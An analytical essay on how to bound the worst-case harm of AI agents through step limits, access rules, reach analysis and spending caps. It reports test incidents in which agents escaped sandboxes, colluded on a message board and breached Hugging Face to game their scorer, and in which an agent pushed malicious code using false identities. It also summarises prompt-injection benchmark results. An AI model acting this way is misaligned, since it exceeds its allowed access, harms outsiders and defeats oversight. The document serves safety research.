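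When an agent's text affects the world through people, the effects depend on what those people are able to do. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) gives two examples involving ChatGPT. A legal team filed a court document with fictitious cases that ChatGPT had generated, and a professor insisted on failing students after ChatGPT falsely claimed to have written their papers. ChatGPT only wrote text in both cases, and the harm in the second came from the professor's authority over grades.

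The search agent has no safe maximum for the same reason. It cannot change any files, but its user may act on a wrong answer about a drug dose. The email assistant's case is worse because no one can list its future readers or what they could do. The trading bot's order also reaches other people through the market, but an order for 100 shares in a listed company will rarely change what anyone does.

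The remaining feature is the lack of a common unit for harm. The trading bot can lose only money, whereas the email assistant could reveal a client list, insult a friend or accept a ruinous contract. The worst case depends on how these harms are ranked, and owners would rank them differently. This is less of a problem than the other features, because planners can use a separate limit for each unit. For example, a mailbox of 20,000 messages can leak at most 20,000. The other features (general-purpose tools, interacting steps, new actions and human readers) can remove the limit even when there is only one unit.

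### Osogami's case for limiting the number of steps

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, takes a more optimistic view of action spaces. He wants something that regulators could measure to prevent human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. Existing rules often use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

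Training compute is a poor measure of agents that gain much of their ability by searching and planning at length while they run. Osogami also rejects measuring the compute agents use while running, because they can store results and reuse them later, which makes it unclear what counts as one run. Many people may also run the same agent in parallel, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous loophole.

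Other safety researchers have proposed limiting how much an agent may change the state of its environment. Osogami objects that nobody can define or observe the full state of the real world. He says an action space is "well-defined at development" because people design it. Designers can leave out inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and include only actions that are individually acceptable in normal conditions. He thinks the remaining danger comes from long sequences of these actions.

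Osogami proposes extending the permitted length of action sequences in small steps. If experience has shown that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk, a regulator may treat sequences of T actions as low risk and allow agents to take T actions before a person has to intervene. Developers would submit a description of the permitted actions, a proposed limit and the safety evidence from shorter sequences. When several agents work together, the regulator would count all their connected actions against one limit. Osogami suggests counting only actions that interact with the outside world and ignoring steps of internal reasoning.

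A step limit can be set without insight into the model, and for some agents it gives a true worst case. If a refund agent can pay at most £40 at each step and the payments simply add up, a limit of 100 steps caps the total at £4,000.

When an agent has general-purpose tools, its list of tools is well defined but its action space is not, so three parts of the proposal stop working.

Designers can no longer leave out just the dangerous actions, because "run a command" is a single entry on the list and covers both viewing files and erasing them. The only sure way to exclude the dangerous actions is to remove the tool.

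The step count also no longer reliably measures how much an agent does. An agent can write a program in one tool call and start it in the next, and the program can then send 10,000 messages, though only two tool calls are counted. A counter outside the agent could count messages as they leave the machine, which would fit Osogami's idea of counting only outward actions. But he suggests enforcing the limit by having the agent track its own actions and shut itself down when it reaches the limit.

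The safety evidence is the hardest part of the scheme to make work. Since no one can try every sequence of even ten actions, the evidence would have to come from a sample of what agents usually do. Risk can also jump within a single step, as when the office agent pays an invoice after changing the bank details. Osogami concedes that length is not a direct proxy for risk and that he has no solution for agents that come to cooperate by chance. He offers the scheme as a baseline for further work.

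One of his conditions removes much of the disagreement. He considers an agent "not yet fit for deployment" if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure the safety of the individual actions in it. Applied literally, that would rule out most agents with an unrestricted shell or browser, regardless of any step limit. His claim then works better as a requirement on developers than as a description of the agents they now sell.

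### Unsanctioned actions in the UK's tests

An operator's idea of what an agent can do may be badly incomplete, and a test in July 2026 gave clear evidence of this. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the test, in which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

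| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 comes from its developer, Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). About a fifth of the model's runs therefore went out of bounds.

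In the most serious run, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

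AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It adds that several cases came close to causing harm, that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI stresses that the public does not get models in this form and that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

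AISI's list included internet access, which AISI had granted so that agents could download the software they needed. AISI did not anticipate that they would direct actions at real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. The entry on the list was accurate, but nobody had worked out everything that internet access allowed. Most of the features in the table above were present: a general-purpose connection, a long chain of steps, effects that ran through a human reviewer, and accounts that one agent created and others later used.

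### Whether clearer instructions would have been enough

AISI counts the missing instruction among the causes, and its researchers later tested something close to one possible remedy, a clear rule against affecting outsiders. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. A simulator without internet access supplied all the responses, so nothing reached a real person.

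Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to that summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section that explicitly ruled out the attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

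The explicit section reduced the rate from 100% to 12%, which is a large improvement. An operator who wants fewer incidents should certainly write such instructions. But the instruction only changed how often the agent chose the action, and the action stayed in the action space. (The researchers point out that operators normally give such limits in the opening instructions, where they might carry more weight than in a summary.)

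The experiment is also relevant to Osogami's step limits. Each continuation was limited to 50 turns, and the attack went ahead within that limit in every sample without the explicit ban. But the agent started from the summary of a long earlier run, so the full sequence was longer than 50 turns.

Asking the model what it would be wrong to do is no better as a safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned seven models directly about the same situation. Six of them frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

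Simulated tests also have a weakness, because a model's reasoning sometimes includes remarks that the setting looks like a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because its reasoning included such remarks too often for them to trust the result.

Models differ widely, which is another reason to distrust limits based on observed behaviour. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports what happened when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. A tester who had tried only the model that never attacked might have concluded that there was nothing to limit.

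AISI (2026) concluded in October that evaluation environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This is the argument for a policy-independent bound, applied to testing.

In four other incidents, the operators' list was wrong. Anthropic reports that its models were taking cybersecurity tests whose instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched a large body of transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these in a second scan, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

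Such events therefore look rare, at least in Anthropic's records and as assessed by its own model. Their rarity lowers the expected loss but doesn't reduce the worst case.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the cyber skills of several models in sandboxes, which are environments meant to contain whatever runs inside them. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal store but were not supposed to reach the public internet or one another. They reached both, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

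OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one production machine, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said early on that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, according to The Record.

The best independent counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack,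 more than 90% quickly joined it.

In most cases, the agents that started this had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

Simple addition works for chargers because no charger makes another more powerful, but it fails for these agents. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. Multiplying the most that one isolated agent could do by 1,200 would therefore not have given OpenAI a valid upper limit.

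Agents had been leaving one another notes in the package store since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. The store failed under heavy agent activity on 4 July. Over the next two days OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the weak points it had found and restricted the requests agents could make.

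Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew of, but by 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave messages and had reached the public internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

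The breach should not be read as typical of AI agents. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and most of the activity came from an internal prototype model that it did not intend to release. The evaluation also rewarded agents for breaking into things. The independent investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, though they state that they disclosed any other removal important to their conclusions.

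An email assistant built on an ordinary commercial model is very unlikely to do anything like that. But an operator who wants to work out its worst case faces the same difficulty OpenAI did. A list of blocked routes sets a limit only if it includes every route, and OpenAI's list was wrong twice in two weeks. Access rules that allow only a few listed actions avoid that particular problem.

### Proving a limit by analysing the model

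An agent's open-ended set of actions would matter much less if someone could prove that its model never chooses a harmful action. Yao (2025) argues in the preprint *The Alignment Trap* that no such proof is practical for capable AI systems. This is one of five barriers to safe AI that he claims exist, and most of the others concern whether training can produce a safe model.

Yao treats a policy π as a function that turns an input x into an output π(x), and uses a function H to measure how harmful an output is. The policy is perfectly safe if

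H(π(x)) = 0 for every input x.

He argues that deciding whether a given policy passes this test is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, one counterexample is enough to prove that the answer is no. Here, that would be an input that makes the policy do harm. Proving that the policy passes means ruling out every such input. The "complete" problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves every case of them in reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

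The proof turns a question about logic into a question about safety. Suppose an email agent behaves well whenever the formula "the recipient is in the address book, or the owner has approved the message" is true, and leaks the mailbox whenever it is false. The agent is perfectly safe only if the formula can never be false. This formula is false when the recipient is not in the address book and the owner has not approved the message, so the agent is unsafe.

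The check covered all four combinations of two yes-or-no facts. A formula with 300 such facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The same construction works for any formula, so a method that quickly verified every agent would also quickly decide whether any given formula is always true, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

Testing does not solve this problem. Yao observes that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and fails on another input. The result also holds if a small error rate is allowed, as long as that rate is lower than the smallest nonzero failure rate the policy could have. In the example with 300 facts, the smallest nonzero failure rate could be one combination in 2 × 10⁹⁰.

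Larger tolerances are easier to verify, and Yao seems to us to overstate the difficulty. He holds that highly capable systems need a failure rate below one in a billion, and that verifying this is infeasible for complex ones. But a tester who draws inputs at random and sees no failure in three billion trials can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion. At 1,000 decisions a second, the speed in one of Yao's own examples, the trials would take about 35 days. The main weakness of random testing is that its result holds only if the test inputs resemble the ones the agent will receive in use. An email assistant, for example, gets messages from strangers, some of whom will be looking for a message that makes it fail.

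The standard reply to a result like Yao's is that worst-case complexity describes the hardest members of a class and does not determine how hard a particular system is to check. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete in general, but anyone can see that "it is raining or it is not raining" is always true. Likewise, checking a model that can only answer "spam" or "not spam" and is connected to two folders requires no search. Developers can choose to build a system that is easy to check. Yao mentions verification tools for neural networks that have shown promise on specific, bounded problems, and one of the three options he sees for the future is to keep systems simple enough to verify.

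Yao thinks worst cases matter more for advanced AI than for ordinary algorithms. He notes that programmers use the sorting method Quicksort, although it is slow in the worst case, because it is fast on average. But he thinks a capable AI system with the wrong goals searches for edge cases, which turns every deployment into a worst case. A system might also behave well in testing and badly afterwards, and good average behaviour is not very reassuring when one failure could be catastrophic.

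These are good reasons to worry about the worst input to a given model, but Yao's theorem is about the hardest model to check among all possible models. Searching for edge cases does not make a particular model hard to check. The theorem rules out a method that verifies every model quickly, but leaves open whether someone could verify the model in a particular email assistant.

That reply is weaker than it may sound, because it includes no proof for any actual model. Such a proof would have to cover a system with billions of parameters and an input that can include any text a stranger writes. Until someone produces one, an operator cannot use the possibility of a proof as a limit.

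A finished proof would also depend on H, which someone has to write down. That is easy for the spam filter, because an output is either the right folder or the wrong one. For an email assistant, H would have to give the harm of every possible message to every possible reader. Even if the proof showed that the model never writes certain kinds of message, the operator would still need to know what every reader might do with the messages it does write.

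## Permissions as a limit on what an agent can reach

The software that runs an agent's tool calls follows access rules that people wrote and an operator can read. One substitute for a device's rated power is therefore the worst the agent could do with its access, which the operator can work out from the rules instead of from the agent's behaviour.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, writes that an agent's blast radius (the records, accounts, systems or money that one failure could affect) depends on what the agent can actually do, regardless of what its prompt warns against. In Jarmak's example incident, a single failure could reach both a database and the data needed to restore it.

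Security specialists at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, give companies a similar rule, "The model is never the control," quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They consider "default-deny" the most important pattern for agent security. Under default-deny, the software that runs tool calls refuses every call that no rule allows.

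### Permission and reach

A list of an agent's permissions, the actions that the access rules directly allow, is only the start of the calculation. The agent's reach is everything it can bring about with those permissions, including through other programs, agents and people. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* makes the same distinction but calls reach "authority". In its example, Alice is allowed to read a password file and to send messages to Bob, who has no permission to read the file. If Alice copies the text to Bob, he learns what it contains without anyone breaking a rule.

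Programs often have access to far more than their task needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, gives the copying program two file names. Because the user could name any file, the program needs access to all the user's files. The second, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, gives the program two files that the user's shell has already opened, so it could do the job with access to nothing else. An AI agent that runs under its owner's login has the same broad access as `cp`.

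An operator can work out reach by drawing a graph with an arrow from each program to everything it has permission to use. Whether one program, Bob, will ever see the password file depends on what another program, Alice, does, and nobody can predict that in general. But if no path connects the file to Bob, he cannot get it whatever Alice does. Miller and Shapiro describe the result as a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The "no" is a policy-independent bound. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it could eventually do.

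### Two allowed actions that add up to a leak

Suppose a law firm lets an assistant read 2,000 confidential client files and send email to any address. Neither permission alone would let the assistant leak the files, provided it had no other way to read them or pass them on. With both, it can email all 2,000 files to a stranger without breaking any rule.

The stranger may be able to start the leak by writing to the assistant. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. The AWS and SANS specialists advise against letting any one agent combine access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content.

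Splitting the work between two agents is not enough alone to keep client files inside a firm. Suppose one agent reads the files and writes notes to a shared folder, and a second agent reads that folder and sends email. Neither agent can both read the files and send email, but the contents of the files can still leave the firm through the notes.

An operator can find this route without knowing anything about either model. The operator marks the client files, then marks every agent that can read something marked and every place where a marked agent can write, and repeats this until no new marks appear. If an outside address is marked, the files could leave. Each round adds at least one mark or ends the search, so a computer can search even a large firm's graph very quickly.

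| Arrangement | Most files that could leave the firm |
|---|---|
| One agent reads files but cannot send email | 0 |
| One agent reads files and sends email | 2,000 |
| Two agents share a notes folder | 2,000 |
| Two agents share no folder or channel | 0 |
| One agent reads one client's 50 files and sends email | 50 |

These figures are worst cases in the sense of W, with files as the unit. They hold whatever the agents write, as long as the graph is complete and the software enforces it. (A cap on the number of messages could lower them further, but that is a limit on volume, not on access.)

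The figures can also be too high, because the search treats every program on the path as hostile. Miller and Shapiro criticise earlier security research for making this assumption everywhere, even though some programs exist to enforce limits. Suppose all the assistant's mail goes through a gateway that delivers only to the firm's 60 staff. The gateway is ordinary code, so an engineer can read it and rely on what it does. A sensible compromise is to treat the models as hostile and trust only the programs that someone has inspected.

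### When reach can be computed

The marking search works because the permissions stay fixed. Real systems also have rules for changing permissions. An owner can share a file, an administrator can create an account, and an agent can start other agents and pass access on to them. The question is then whether some sequence of allowed changes could give a particular right to a party that should not have it.

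Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question with an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, a command for sharing might check that Sam owns a file and then add "read" to Joe's cell for it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

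The test makes sense only after someone decides whom to trust. An owner can always share a file, so a table that includes the owner always fails. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing the trusted parties first and testing what the others could do.

They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system of this kind. Their proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row stands for one cell of the tape and owns the next row, which keeps the cells in order. A row's rights over itself represent the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's current state.

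One command then reproduces each step of the machine. It checks for the old symbol and state, deletes them and adds the new ones. If the machine needs more tape, the command also creates a row. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state, so none can decide whether an arbitrary table is safe.

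The result applies to the whole class of systems. Harrison and colleagues stress that it does not rule out proving a particular system safe, or finding an algorithm for a restricted family. They gave such an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the 1976 paper, including a faulty assumption in a proof about this family, and published a correction. The family is very limited, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

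If no command can create anything, the question is decidable, but Harrison and colleagues showed that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

A different restriction makes the question easy. *Take-grant* systems have two special rights. A program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other has, and a program with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety a computer can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Take-grant comes from that system, and the decision is fast even though programs can create any number of new objects.

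The speed comes from the simplicity of the rules. If every party is an active program willing to cooperate, a right can spread to any program connected to its holder by a chain of take or grant links, whatever the direction of the links. Suppose a deployment agent can take rights from a build agent. The build agent can still get the deployment agent's access to a password store. The build agent creates a new folder, and the deployment agent takes from it the right to grant access rights to that folder. The deployment agent uses that right to place its password access in the folder, and the build agent takes it out. Finding every program a right could reach therefore only requires following links.

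The take-grant rules that allow this speed cannot express many things a company would want. A program with the grant right over another can pass on any right it has, so a company cannot let an agent share read access but not write access. These restrictions make the worst case computable. Anyone who lets agents create accounts, start other agents and exchange permissions under arbitrary conditions may be unable to compute one at all.

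Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that fixed permissions cannot govern AI agents. They describe an agent whose prompt tells it to simulate an arbitrary Turing machine and to delete the system's files only if the machine halts. Predicting whether the agent will attempt the deletion would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible in general.

A limit based on access does not require predicting whether the agent will delete files. If the rules allow the agent to delete them, the operator counts them as lost, and otherwise the software refuses the attempt. Shi and colleagues are right that permissions do not distinguish good uses from bad ones. An agent that may read email can summarise a meeting or look for password-reset links, and anyone setting a worst-case limit has to assume that it looks for the links.

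### Access that only narrows

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes restricted rules for agents that hand work to other agents. A gateway between the agents and their tools checks every call against a signed record of the session, which the models cannot alter. The record includes a scope for each agent:

S = (R, A, D, X),

where R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle and X the pairs of action types that it may not combine. When an agent delegates, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the scope of the child's role:

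S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

A child agent keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both its parent's scope and its own role's scope, and it inherits every prohibition from either. For example, if a parent may read and email files A and B, and the child's role covers reading and deleting files B and C, the child may only read file B. Nothing the child does can widen its scope, so the difficulty that Harrison and colleagues found does not arise.

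The gateway also keeps a budget, with ceilings on the number of delegations, irreversible effects, computing cost and the total blast radius, among others. For the blast radius, someone scores each resource between 0 and 1. Muruaga's default formula is 0.4 times the breadth of the effect, plus 0.4 times its irreversibility, plus 0.2 times the sensitivity of the data. A customer's personal record, rated 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 on these, scores 0.72. Muruaga's other illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.78 for an email to an outsider and 0.88 for a production database.

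By default, each delegated agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's. In the table's example, the first agent has a ceiling of 1.0, uses 0.14 on a calendar entry, and then delegates to a second agent, which delegates again without using anything.

| Agent | Ceiling | Already spent | Left | Resources within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Calendar entry, team document, customer record, outside email |
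| Second | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 | Calendar entry, team document |
| Third | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.35 | Calendar entry |

Muruaga defines an agent's maximal blast radius as the set of resources that are both in its scope and within its remaining budget, and proves that this set never grows along a chain of delegations. The proof takes four steps:

1. The child's resources are a subset of the parent's, because the gateway keeps only those in both scopes.
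2. The child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and the child starts with everything the parent has already spent on its account. The child therefore has no more budget left than the parent.
3. Any resource that fits the child's remaining budget also fits the parent's.
4. A resource in the child's maximal blast radius is in its scope and within its budget. By steps 1 and 3 it is also in the parent's scope and budget, so it belongs to the parent's maximal blast radius.

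The same argument applies at every later delegation. An attacker who takes over the third agent in the table gets at most a calendar entry, however cleverly the attack manipulates the model.

The proof compares a child only with its parent, so it does not limit the total a group can spend. An agent with 0.86 left could start ten children in parallel, each with 0.56 left, and together they could spend 5.6. A parent that keeps spending after it delegates could also end up with less budget than its child, which would break step 2. An implementation needs one counter shared by the whole session, which solves both problems.

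The scores are a weaker basis for a limit than the power rating on a charger's label. An engineer can measure 7 kW, but the 0.78 for an outside email is a judgement, and it is the same whether the email contains a greeting or a client list. Muruaga requires only that the scores stay consistent along the chain, and acknowledges that their values determine how tight the limit is. A total of 1.0 has no unit, so an operator cannot convert it into files or pounds.

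### Forbidden combinations and the test results

The pairs in X address the law firm's leak. The firm forbids its agents to both read confidential files and email outsiders in one session, and the gateway records which types of action they have already taken. Once an assistant has done one, it can't do the other for the rest of the session. Delegating the email to another agent doesn't get around the rule, because all agents in a session share one history.

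Muruaga proves that if every prohibited outcome needs some pair of action types, and the set of forbidden pairs X contains at least one such pair for each outcome, no sequence of allowed actions can produce any of those outcomes. The gateway would refuse whichever action in the pair came second. It has to consider requests one at a time, or two agents could each take one action of a forbidden pair at the same moment. Forbidding longer sequences covers leaks that no pair describes, such as reading a file, writing it to a new place and then sending that copy internally.

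Muruaga reports 3,154 test instances, but two of the sets overlap, so there are fewer independent cases. The security tests used three public collections of attacks on agents: InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking, travel and workplace messaging. For AgentDojo, the test harness inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, instead of relying on the attack to fool a model. This simulates a model that the attacker fully controls.

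| Attacks | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB, disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| ASB, stealthy | 100% | 30.0% |

The gateway worked best where an attack needed two steps. Most of the direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent needed only one action within the agent's scope, so there was no combination of actions to forbid. On AgentDojo, the reductions in destruction and manipulation came mainly from another check, which refuses actions outside a task description the user gives in advance. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded there, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event.

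The other four succeeded because the list of forbidden pairs did not include reading and then deleting. The defense depends on a complete list. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The defense also depends on correct labels. The remaining stealthy attacks in ASB came from two tools that export data but were labeled "write", so the rule against reading and then sending did not apply to them.

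The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every request that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. On the banking tasks, refusing all such requests cut completion from 68.8% to 50.0%.

These results are promising but preliminary. Muruaga is a single independent researcher who also designed the attacks meant to defeat the system. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and no one has checked the proofs by machine. Muruaga correctly describes the success rates as observed rates, not worst-case bounds. The bound comes from the theorems, and the tests show how often the theorems' assumptions held. The zero rates on AgentDojo are not unique to this design, since Progent, a system that enforces rules on individual tools, also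 let no attacks through in a comparison that Muruaga ran.

The forbidden combinations also apply only within one session. An agent that reads a file in the morning and sends an email in a new session that afternoon passes every check, if it can store what it read. Muruaga documents this gap and leaves it to future work. To enforce a limit over a month, an operator has to keep a month of history, and an ordinary assistant would use up most of the allowed pairs within a few days.

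### Groups that exceed their members' limits

The rules in *Bounded Agents* cover authority passed down from a person to an agent and its helpers. Many companies will instead have separate agents, set up by different departments, that affect one another through shared queues and folders. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that checking each agent's permissions separately is not enough for such groups, and asks how much authority an agent has once its permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence.

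Parisel draws the company as a tree, with the whole organisation at the root, then divisions, departments and individual resources. The distance between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Two sensitive resources in Finance, at depth 2, are 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, apart. A Finance resource and an Engineering resource share only the Operations division, at depth 1, so they are 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219, apart. An agent exceeds its budget if any two of the actions that it can take or influence are further apart than a chosen limit, which is 0.5 in Parisel's example.

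In the example, Parisel's analysis flags a pair of agents even though both are well within the budget. The first can write wire transfers and write to a queue of signing authorisations. The second reads that queue and a software release manifest. Their own permissions span 0.055 and 0.219, and the first agent's total rises only to 0.219 when it includes what the second can do. But an entry in the queue can release the manifest, so the agent that controls the approvals can also influence the agent that uses them.

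In a second pair, arranged the opposite way, one agent requests a release and writes the evidence for it, and the other reads the evidence and decides. Each agent is again within its budget, but the requester can influence the decision on its own request. Companies have long guarded against this among their staff by not letting anyone approve their own expenses.

Parisel's method can miss a worst case because it ignores any link between two agents that is weaker than a threshold, 0.219 in the example. For agents connected through a shared resource, the link's strength is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. In the law firm, the first agent writes only to the notes folder and the second reads only that folder. The distance is zero, so the analysis drops the link through which all 2,000 files could leave.

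Parisel intends this, arguing that ordinary controls should govern the shared folder. The link would count if the agents could also message each other directly, because the method would then compare everything that either agent can do. An operator can get a true upper limit by setting the threshold to zero, but this keeps every link and will flag many harmless ones.

The method also gives no figure for the group, and Parisel leaves deriving a coalition's limits from its members' individual limits to future work. The distances measure how far apart two resources are in the company, not how much damage an action would do, so the method doesn't distinguish reading a file from deleting it. The example is hypothetical, and Parisel reports no tests on a real company's agents. The analysis seems most useful for finding pairs of agents that someone should review before an attacker finds them.

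### Messages and faulty software

An agent's access rules don't limit what people do after reading its messages. Suppose the law firm's gateway delivers the assistant's email only to the firm's 60 staff. The assistant can't email files directly to outsiders, but one of the staff can pay invoices and another can change the locks, and a persuasive message might lead either of them to do so. The operator could treat all 60 people as hostile and add their permissions to the assistant's reach, but that reach would then include nearly everything the firm owns.

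Neither proposal covers the effect of an agent's messages on the people who receive them. Muruaga's gateway checks an action's type and target but not whether its content is benign, and Parisel's graph contains only agents. In the AISI test, a maintainer's refusal kept out malicious code that no access rule would have blocked. The operator can limit the effect of messages by limiting what the agent may write. If an assistant can only choose among five approved replies, someone can read all five and consider what a recipient might do with each, but the assistant loses most of its usefulness.

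The other weakness is the software that enforces the rules. Muruaga assumes that an attacker cannot compromise the gateway, the stored policies or the signing keys. Miller and Shapiro set aside implementation faults and covert channels, which are ways of passing information through side effects such as timing. A permission graph for OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 would have had an arrow to the internal package store and none to Hugging Face. The agents reached Hugging Face through weaknesses in the software between them and the internet.

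The software that enforces permissions is much easier to check than a model. Muruaga's reference version has about 2,500 lines of code, which an engineer could read in a few days. But if one gateway enforces permissions for ten thousand agents, a fault in it affects all of them at once, so the operator cannot treat their failures as independent.

One precaution is to calculate reach again, assuming the gateway has failed. The agent's reach then depends on the passwords and network connections available to the machine that runs it. If the law firm's file-reading agent runs on a machine with an internet connection, all 2,000 files could leave, but none can leave directly if the machine has no route out of the building's network. The AWS and SANS specialists apply the same reasoning to recovery and recommend keeping backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent cannot access with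 its credentials.

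## Caps on money, orders and messages

A cap limits how much an agent can do with the actions its access rules allow. It applies to a measured quantity, such as dollars or messages, and something other than the agent enforces it. Caps are the closest counterpart to a charger's rated power, because the limit for a whole fleet is again the sum of the individual limits.

### Ten thousand purchasing agents

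Suppose a company runs 10,000 purchasing agents, and its bank refuses any payment that would take an agent above $500 for the day. If agent *i* has a daily cap of *cᵢ*, the fleet's spending in one day, S, satisfies

S ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

With 10,000 caps of $500, S is at most $5 million. The limit holds whether the agents work well, all share a bug, or are all controlled by a thief.

The figure covers only one day. If nobody intervenes, the fleet can spend $35 million in a week and $150 million in 30 days, so the company's exposure depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. It also depends on how the bank defines a day. If the count resets at midnight, each agent can spend $500 just before and $500 just after, and the fleet can spend $10 million in a few minutes. The bank can prevent this by applying the limit to any 24-hour period.

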